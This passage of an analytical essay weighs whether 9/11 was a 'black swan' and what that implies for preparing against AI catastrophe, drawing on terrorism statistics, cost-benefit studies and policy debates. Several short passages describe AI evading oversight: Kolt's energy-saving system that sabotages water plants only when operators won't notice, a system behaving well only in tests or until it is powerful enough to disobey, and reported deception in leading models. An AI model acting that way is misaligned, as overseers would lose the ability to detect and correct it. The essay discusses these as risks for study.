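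The committee approved its review on August 31, 2026, at the memorial to United Flight 93 in Pennsylvania. In the eleventh of its 20 recommendations, it tells the government to address "'Black Swan' Risks Posed by AI Advancement". The recommendation does not explain the term and describes something rather different from Taleb's idea. The committee worries that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could make it much easier for terrorists and other rogue actors to carry out more destructive attacks, for example with a biological weapon. AI companies try to stop their models from helping, but the committee considers such use "difficult to fully control". The recommendation does not mention AI acting on its own.

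The danger that terrorists will use AI to get weapons of mass destruction is hardly outside regular expectations. The committee writes that AI will "amplify existing risks", and recalls that the 9/11 Commission stressed the risk of terrorists getting such weapons. Before 2001, analysts had in fact applied their method for anticipating surprise attacks to these weapons. Kolt cites researchers who reported in 2022 that they had repurposed a drug-discovery system and in under six hours had designs for the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. If terrorists ever do the same, investigators will easily find earlier warnings. "Tail risk" would therefore have been a better name than "black swan" for what the committee has in mind.

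The committee then asks officials to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools away from rogue actors. It also wants the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, with rigorous testing, human oversight and protection for civil liberties. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* criticizes the document for spending about a tenth of its length on AI without making clear what specific measure could prevent a disaster.

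The complaint is fair, because the committee is specific elsewhere. It wants members of Congress with access to secrets to repeat their security training in each new Congress, and it wants the Office of Personnel Management to create a career field for counterintelligence, the work of stopping foreign spies. But it names no agency, duty or deadline when it discusses the misuse of AI. Even in its recommendation on the private sector, which bears most directly on Buchanan's point, the committee asks the agencies to share threat information with companies and learn how the companies see the threats, but does not ask companies to report anything. The committee may be vague because it has limited power over how companies build their models.

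The members also switch between the two readings of September 11. At the July hearing of the House Intelligence Committee, Elise Stefanik, who co-chaired the review, asked whether using aircraft as weapons had really been so far-fetched, given that al-Qaeda had already attacked the USS Cole with a boat. She answered, "In retrospect, the answer is easy: No." Her "in retrospect" is a fairly clear case of hindsight bias. In August the chairman, Rick Crawford, told the committee never to stop asking whether the country was ready for "the threat we have not yet imagined", and moments later urged it to confront "the vulnerabilities we can see today". Both are worth doing, but imagining new threats is a different task from dealing with known vulnerabilities. In *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, his testimony to the same review, Bruce Hoffman doubts that the attacks were fundamentally an intelligence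 failure. He cites the August 2001 brief as the thirty-sixth such warning, which makes it sound more repetitive than it was.

The committee also applies the example to dangers other than AI. It calls the country's defences against foreign spies "eerily similar" to its defences against terrorism before 2001, and Crawford has warned of a "counterintelligence version of September 11th". We can't learn very much about any one threat from an analogy that fits so many equally well. The committee also admits that the original lesson did some harm. A press release by Byers (2026), *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report*, describes nearly 20 years of "understandable myopia on counterterrorism", during which hostile states got too little attention. Taleb makes the same complaint about the Maginot Line, but here it comes from people who helped to fund the effort they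 are criticising.

### A catastrophe that people have predicted

An AI catastrophe would be one of the most widely predicted disasters in history. Kolt cites several surveys in which AI researchers expressed concern about catastrophic harm, and a 2023 public statement on the subject signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, among others. Before September 11, the American public gave terrorism no such attention. If Taleb wouldn't call COVID-19 a black swan, it is hard to see how the kind of catastrophe these people describe could count as an outlier in his sense.

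Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, is also a known unknown. People have named it and argue about when it will arrive and what it will do, whereas black swans tend to be things that nobody had thought to name.

The usual reply is that the form and timing of an AI catastrophe may still surprise everybody. "AGI" covers many possible systems with different strengths and weaknesses. Each detail added to a scenario also makes it less probable, because two events together can't be more likely than either one of them. An actual catastrophe would therefore probably differ from the published scenarios.

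This is true, but it is also true of nearly anything described in enough detail, including September 11. The missing details matter only if a defender needs them. Knowing that a hijacker might want the controls was enough reason to lock a cockpit door, even without knowing the date or the building. The prediction that AI may go badly wrong is much vaguer, and nobody can tell from it what precautions to take. The reply has some force here, because people can loudly repeat a general prediction for decades and still be surprised by an event in which people die. But the committee's own scenario, a terrorist with a chatbot and a biological weapon, is specific.

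The two readings lead to different recommendations for AI. If September 11 was a black swan, the lesson is robustness, such as hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail, whatever the cause. If the attacks followed a series of neglected warnings, the lesson is to detect dangers better and pay more attention to warnings. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities, and somebody with the power to act would have to read the results. The committee's eleventh recommendation has "Black Swan" in its heading, but it mostly belongs to the second approach because it emphasizes collection, analysis and warning. Kolt's principles draw on both approaches.

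### Misjudging a known possibility

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024), the computer scientists Lee, Park and colleagues suggest a way to keep part of each reading. They argue that black swans can occur even in an unchanging world, contrary to the common assumption, if people misjudge how likely an event is and how good or bad it would be. Their example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed within 72 hours in 2008. They say that only investors' beliefs about the bank changed in that time.

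They work this out with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which someone moves between states by choosing actions, each with certain probabilities and rewards. One version represents the real world, and another represents the world as people perceive it, with two distortions that psychologists have found: people feel losses more than equal gains, and they misjudge the probabilities of rare events. A black swan in this sense is a combination of state and action whose value people overestimate and which they believe is impossible, although it has a small real probability.

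The distortions don't change which action looks best in a single decision, but they can in a problem with as few as three states and two steps. Lee and colleagues also show that with longer experience people's estimates approach the world as they perceive it, which still differs from the real one, so experience alone won't correct the mistake.

This fits the Federal Aviation Administration's analysts rather well, since they dismissed suicide hijacking after misreading what bin Laden wanted. The attacks were a real surprise, as Taleb says, even though the possibility had been written down beforehand, as his critics say. The remedy would have been to return to each dismissed possibility and check the assumptions used to dismiss it.

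It fits AI less well, because AI is changing very fast. Lee and colleagues note that any black swan counts as the unchanging kind over a short enough stretch of time, even a single step. That is correct, but it makes the distinction much less informative. A bigger difficulty is that people can misjudge risk in either direction. In the paper's example, people face a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 15. The expected loss is only 10, but most people would buy the insurance. A sceptic about AI risk could say that people who worry about it are doing the same. The theory explains how experts can misjudge a possibility they know about, but it doesn't identify which experts are doing so.

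### Where there is an adversary

Taleb's point that attackers look for whatever nobody is guarding assumes an enemy who watches the defences and adapts. Terrorists who use AI would do that, so the comparison with September 11 fully applies to them. Josh Gottheimer, the review's other co-chair, argued in a statement from his office, *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026), that the attacks took years of planning and dozens of people, and that AI is "collapsing all of that". If he is right, plots will also be harder to detect. The best leads in 2001 came from people who travelled, applied for visas and took flying lessons, and a plot that needs fewer people will leave fewer leads.

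An accident, such as an automated farming system ruining a harvest, involves no enemy, so it is closer to Taleb's tsunami than to September 11.

An AI system with the wrong goals falls somewhere between an accident and a deliberate attack. Kolt imagines one that is supposed to save energy and learns to shut down water treatment plants only in situations that the operators don't notice. The system doesn't need to be hostile to anyone. But if the operators correct every failure they see, the remaining failures will be the ones they weren't looking for, much as with a clever enemy's attacks. Unlike the officials of 2001, who could not test what bin Laden would do, developers can run the same system thousands of times, in whatever conditions they like, before anybody depends on it. They would lose most of that advantage if the system behaved well only during tests.

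## Weighing preparation for an event without precedent

Anyone deciding whether to pay for a precaution has to judge how likely the disaster is. For terrorism there is a long record of smaller attacks to work from, and a power law extends that record to sizes nobody has seen:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−k)

Here P(X ≥ x) is the chance that an event is at least as large as x, m is the smallest size to which the law applies, and k sets how quickly large events become rare. If k is 1.4, events at least ten times as large are 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer. This ratio is the same at every size above m, so attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100, which are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten.

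### The largest attack on record

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, worked from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007. They found that k was about 1.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. They then estimated the chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York, which they put at 2,749 deaths:

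1. They removed the New York attack, so that it could not influence the result.
2. They drew a new list of attacks at random from the rest, allowing the same attack to come up more than once.
3. They fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks on the new list and worked out the chance of at least one attack as large as New York.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the average.

The power law gave about a 30 percent chance of an attack as large as September 11 over the forty years, or 35 percent when the point where the law starts to apply was also estimated from the data. Two other curves, which fit the record about equally well, gave 19 and 11 percent. The 30 percent follows because, under the power law, about one deadly attack in 37,000 would be this large, and terrorists carried out more than 13,000 in the period.

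An event can therefore be the largest on record without being a statistical anomaly, because under a power law the largest event is often much larger than the rest. The next deadliest attack in the database, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people. With k at 1.4, the chance that the largest event is at least five and a half times the size of the runner-up is 5.5^(−1.4), or about 9 percent, regardless of the number of events.

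Clauset and Woodard got a similar answer from data that stops at 1998, which counts against the view that nothing in the past pointed to an attack on this scale. Even Richard Clarke had imagined only hundreds of dead, but a statistician with that data could have told him that thousands were quite possible. *Quantifying the Unexpected* reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the attacks with an upper limit estimated from earlier data, whereas a power law has no upper limit. The conclusion depends partly on the choice of curve, and there have been too few huge attacks to show which curve is right.

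The statistician could not have told Clarke anything about airliners, al-Qaeda or September, because the fit uses only the number of deaths in each attack. That makes it even less specific than strategic warning. It also assumes that attack sizes are independent of one another and come from a process that doesn't change. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned this assumption, and Clauset and Woodard themselves think it would be foolish to believe it in a strong sense.

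Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on how common terrorism would be. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 was 4 to 12 percent. With 2,000 it was 19 to 46 percent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 percent. No such attack came, which was the more likely outcome in the first two cases.

### Which attacks to count

In the comments on a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about the speed of AI progress, two readers argued over whether 2001 broke the trend in terrorism deaths. One thought anyone with data up to 2000 would have been surprised by 2001. This reader had to go back to the kamikaze pilots of the Second World War to find plane crashes that killed more people on the ground than on board. Those pilots killed two people each on average and 389 at most.

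The other reader admitted overstating how common terrorism had been, but replied that several dozen battles, air raids and massacres had killed comparable numbers. The closest case was Pearl Harbor, though a state carried out that attack. Both readers were right about the events they had chosen to count, since September 11 was far outside the record for suicide crashes but not for mass killings.

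More data doesn't remove the problem. When Clauset and Woodard looked only at international attacks, in which the attackers and target come from different countries, their estimate rose from 30 to 48 percent. But the true chance of a huge international attack can't be higher than that of a huge attack of any kind, since the second category includes the first. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but the estimate clearly depends heavily on the choice of class. In the AI debate, where people compare AI with electricity, nuclear weapons or the arrival of human beings, that choice probably matters more than any later calculation.

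### Doors and air marshals

Deciding whether to take a precaution may not require an accurate probability. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller compared hardened cockpit doors with armed air marshals, two American responses to September 11. They assumed that without new security a repeat of the attacks would happen in the United States every ten years, killing 300 people a year on average. They credited better intelligence, screening and other measures on the ground with removing half of this risk. They divided the other half equally among the doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, but counted only a tenth of the marshals' share because marshals are on so few flights.

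| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Reduction in risk | 16.7% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators usually accept a cost of between $1 million and $10 million per life saved. The hardened cockpit doors easily meet that standard, and the air marshals fall far short of it. The equal split is a guess, as Stewart and Mueller more or less admit, but the result doesn't depend on it much. At $10 million per life, the doors are worth having if they remove 1.33 percent of the risk, while the marshals would have to remove 30 percent. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, a later book by the pair puts the marshals' contribution at 0.2 percent.

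The assumption of one attack every ten years is the weakest part, but we can turn the calculation around and ask how often attacks would have to happen for the precaution to pay. If a measure costs C a year and removes a fraction r of the risk of an attack that kills N people, and a life is worth v, it pays when the yearly chance of an attack is higher than

C / (r × N × v)

If an attack would kill 3,000 people and each life is valued at $10 million, the cockpit doors justify their cost if there would otherwise be at least one attack every 125 years. The air marshals justify theirs only if there would otherwise be nearly two a year. We can therefore choose between them without knowing the true frequency. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) did a similar calculation for full-body scanners and found that the scanners would justify their cost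 only if there would otherwise be more than one attack every two years.

This is a good answer to the problem of Taleb's unthanked legislator. On September 10, 2001, an official who relied on the American record would have rejected the doors, because hijackers had killed nobody inside the United States in the preceding years. The official could instead have asked whether a suicide hijacking was likely to happen more than once in 125 years. Clauset and Woodard's 30 percent estimate implies about one attack as deadly as September 11 every 110 years, but it covers attacks anywhere in the world and by any method, so the statistics alone would not quite have justified the doors. The statistics and what the government knew about al-Qaeda probably would have justified them together. Counting the economic damage, which the calculation leaves out, would have strengthened the case.

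The method still requires someone to specify the kind of attack, and Stewart and Mueller considered only exact repeats of September 11. Their calculations leave out other attacks, such as a bomb in the hold, and the harm that a precaution can do. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used a cockpit door of the kind reinforced after September 11 to lock the captain out, then flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

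They also suspect that the best defence costs nothing. Crews and passengers used to cooperate with hijackers because most hijackings ended in negotiation, but on September 11 the passengers of Flight 93 fought back after hearing about the other planes. This supports Taleb's claim that the attack worked partly because it was a surprise, since the same plan began to fail within hours of people learning about it.

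### The cost of the reaction

In the paper that objects to Taleb's definition, Mueller and Stewart argue that an event becomes a black swan mostly because of how people react to it. They compare September 11 with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to its population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did in 2001. Canada responded by tightening airport security and opening a police investigation. The United States invaded Afghanistan and then Iraq, which had no important connection with the September 11 attacks. Mueller and Stewart think anyone could have expected the invasion of Afghanistan to lead to more American deaths than the attacks had.

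They describe the mistake of treating such an event as a sign of more to come when it is an aberration. Nearly everyone in American intelligence expected a second wave of worse attacks, but it never came. More than 75 percent of Americans continued to think that another attack that would kill many people was likely in the near future. Yet an American's yearly chance of being killed by a terrorist is about one in four million, including the September 11 deaths.

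The point about the reaction is convincing, and anyone who uses September 11 to argue for drastic action should address it. The choice between aberration and harbinger is less satisfactory, because a huge attack is neither if attacks follow a power law. In that case, the danger is roughly the same just before and just after the attack, and higher than people had previously thought. Americans may have been wrong to expect a second wave within months, but returning to their earlier estimate would also have been wrong.

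A defender of the security measures could also reply that the measures prevented later attacks. The absence of attacks can't settle this, because it would also be expected if the measures had made no difference. Stewart and Mueller give the reply some support. They credit security on the ground with at least halving the risk of a repeat, and they cite police work that caught terrorists planning to blow up airliners in 2006. But the reply has to be made for each measure separately. Air marshals, for example, had made 59 arrests by the time of the 2008 study, none of them related to terrorism.

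### Losses that nobody recovers from

The other reply is that some losses are permanent. The precautionary principle is the idea that people should avoid an action that might do severe harm, even before science has proved the danger. In a 2014 paper on the principle, Taleb and four co-authors distinguish local harm from irreversible ruin that spreads through a whole system, and they would apply the principle strictly only when there is a risk of ruin. They think genetically modified crops carry that risk but nuclear power doesn't, because the damage from a reactor accident is more limited.

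A society that suffers occasional recoverable losses can average their costs over many years and compare them with the benefits. It can't do this with ruin, because there are no later years to include in the average. Even a small risk of ruin becomes nearly certain to destroy a society that keeps taking it. If an activity carries a 1 percent chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1 percent.

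The condition "go on taking it" matters. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year because people learn to make the activity safer, the total risk over all time is only about 2 percent. The principle also gives little help when every option carries some risk of ruin. For example, a society that gives up a powerful technology may lack it when a pandemic arrives.

The September 11 attacks were terrible but recoverable. The United States was able to count its dead, investigate, install reinforced cockpit doors and argue about the cost. The claim that AI could destroy humanity is therefore much stronger than the example can support. Mueller and Stewart's warning about overreaction, however, assumes that people survive the event.

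### Scenarios where there is no record

There is no record of AI catastrophes to fit a curve to. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose using invented catastrophes to make up for the missing data. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of, and want to move as many as possible from the third group to the second. They borrow Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event in memory is the worst that can happen.

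Their model is an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. One version describes a car bomb at a particular corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023, that scatters radioactive caesium downwind, and asks each company for its likely losses. For AI, the procedure would run like this:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
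2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also watch real events and revise their estimates.
4. The agency combines the answers into an updated estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

In one story by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist gets instructions for a nerve agent from an AI system, makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars during a winter rush hour. They argue that the writers and the underwriters should work independently, and that the stories should include what could have prevented the disaster. They think this would limit both exaggerated fears and complacency, because an implausible story would be checked against an estimate of its probability.

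A procedure like this would have helped to close the gap that the 9/11 Commission found between imagining attacks and preparing for them, but the insurers' Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it looks. The insurers estimate the losses from the buildings and workers they cover, but they don't have to estimate how likely the bomb is. For AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, and underwriters can't learn from their errors if the events never happen. Carpenter and colleagues also assume in their mathematical model that nobody forgets a catastrophe once someone has imagined it. The Federal Aviation Administration described suicide hijacking in writing in 1999, but that did not help prevent the attacks.

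The stories could be more useful for comparing precautions. Companies that make DNA to order can check their orders for dangerous sequences. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better checks cost $500 million a year and remove a tenth of the risk of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. By the formula used for the doors, the checks are worth their cost if the yearly chance of such a pandemic is above one in 2,000. People who disagree widely about AI could agree that the chance is higher than that.

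The same calculation doesn't help anyone choose measures against extinction. With eight billion deaths, the threshold falls to about one in 16 million, so almost any measure passes if someone believes it removes a tenth of the risk. Nobody knows how to check that belief for a kind of AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates for AI altogether. They write that a sound probability needs either a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. Forecasters' numbers often differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies prove wrong.

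Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is close to what Taleb calls robustness but includes limiting the damage and adapting afterwards. Governments would fund research on risks, require developers to report failures, protect whistleblowers, build early warning systems and help defenders use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They think such rules would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. If the rules did work, many applications would depend on a few models, and one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s.

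The argument about single points of failure is strong and applies to almost any kind of shock. The argument from missing probabilities is weaker, because a government with a limited budget still has to judge what is likely when it decides how much resilience to buy and against what. The cockpit doors show that even a very rough judgment can be good enough.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since gone further. In November 2026 they announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say they want to make it central. They see alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, as only one part of the defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they see little hope in a defence that depends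 on every model being safe. They also plan to test whether AI can automate AI research, to get early warning if it can.

People who expect irreversible harm answer that resilience only works if recovery is possible. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls for urgent work on governance and alignment, and suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. Yudkowsky has for years made a better argument, that people will have to get alignment right on the first attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. People made ordinary technologies safe by learning from accidents, but if this attempt failed, nobody would be left to learn from it and try again.

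Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system has to perform well on minor tasks before people trust it with important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly will not be given control of a power grid. But this process could miss a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop obeying. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. Those who fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, expect it to evade detection. Experience with weaker systems cannot fully settle this disagreement, though a long record of detecting deception in increasingly capable systems should be some evidence that detection will keep working.

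The two sides could still agree on a good deal, including reporting rules, whistleblower protection and early warning. Their clearest conflict is over publishing the weights of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour publication because it spreads the means of defence, but they admit that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That is sensible for a policy a government can reverse, but nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them.
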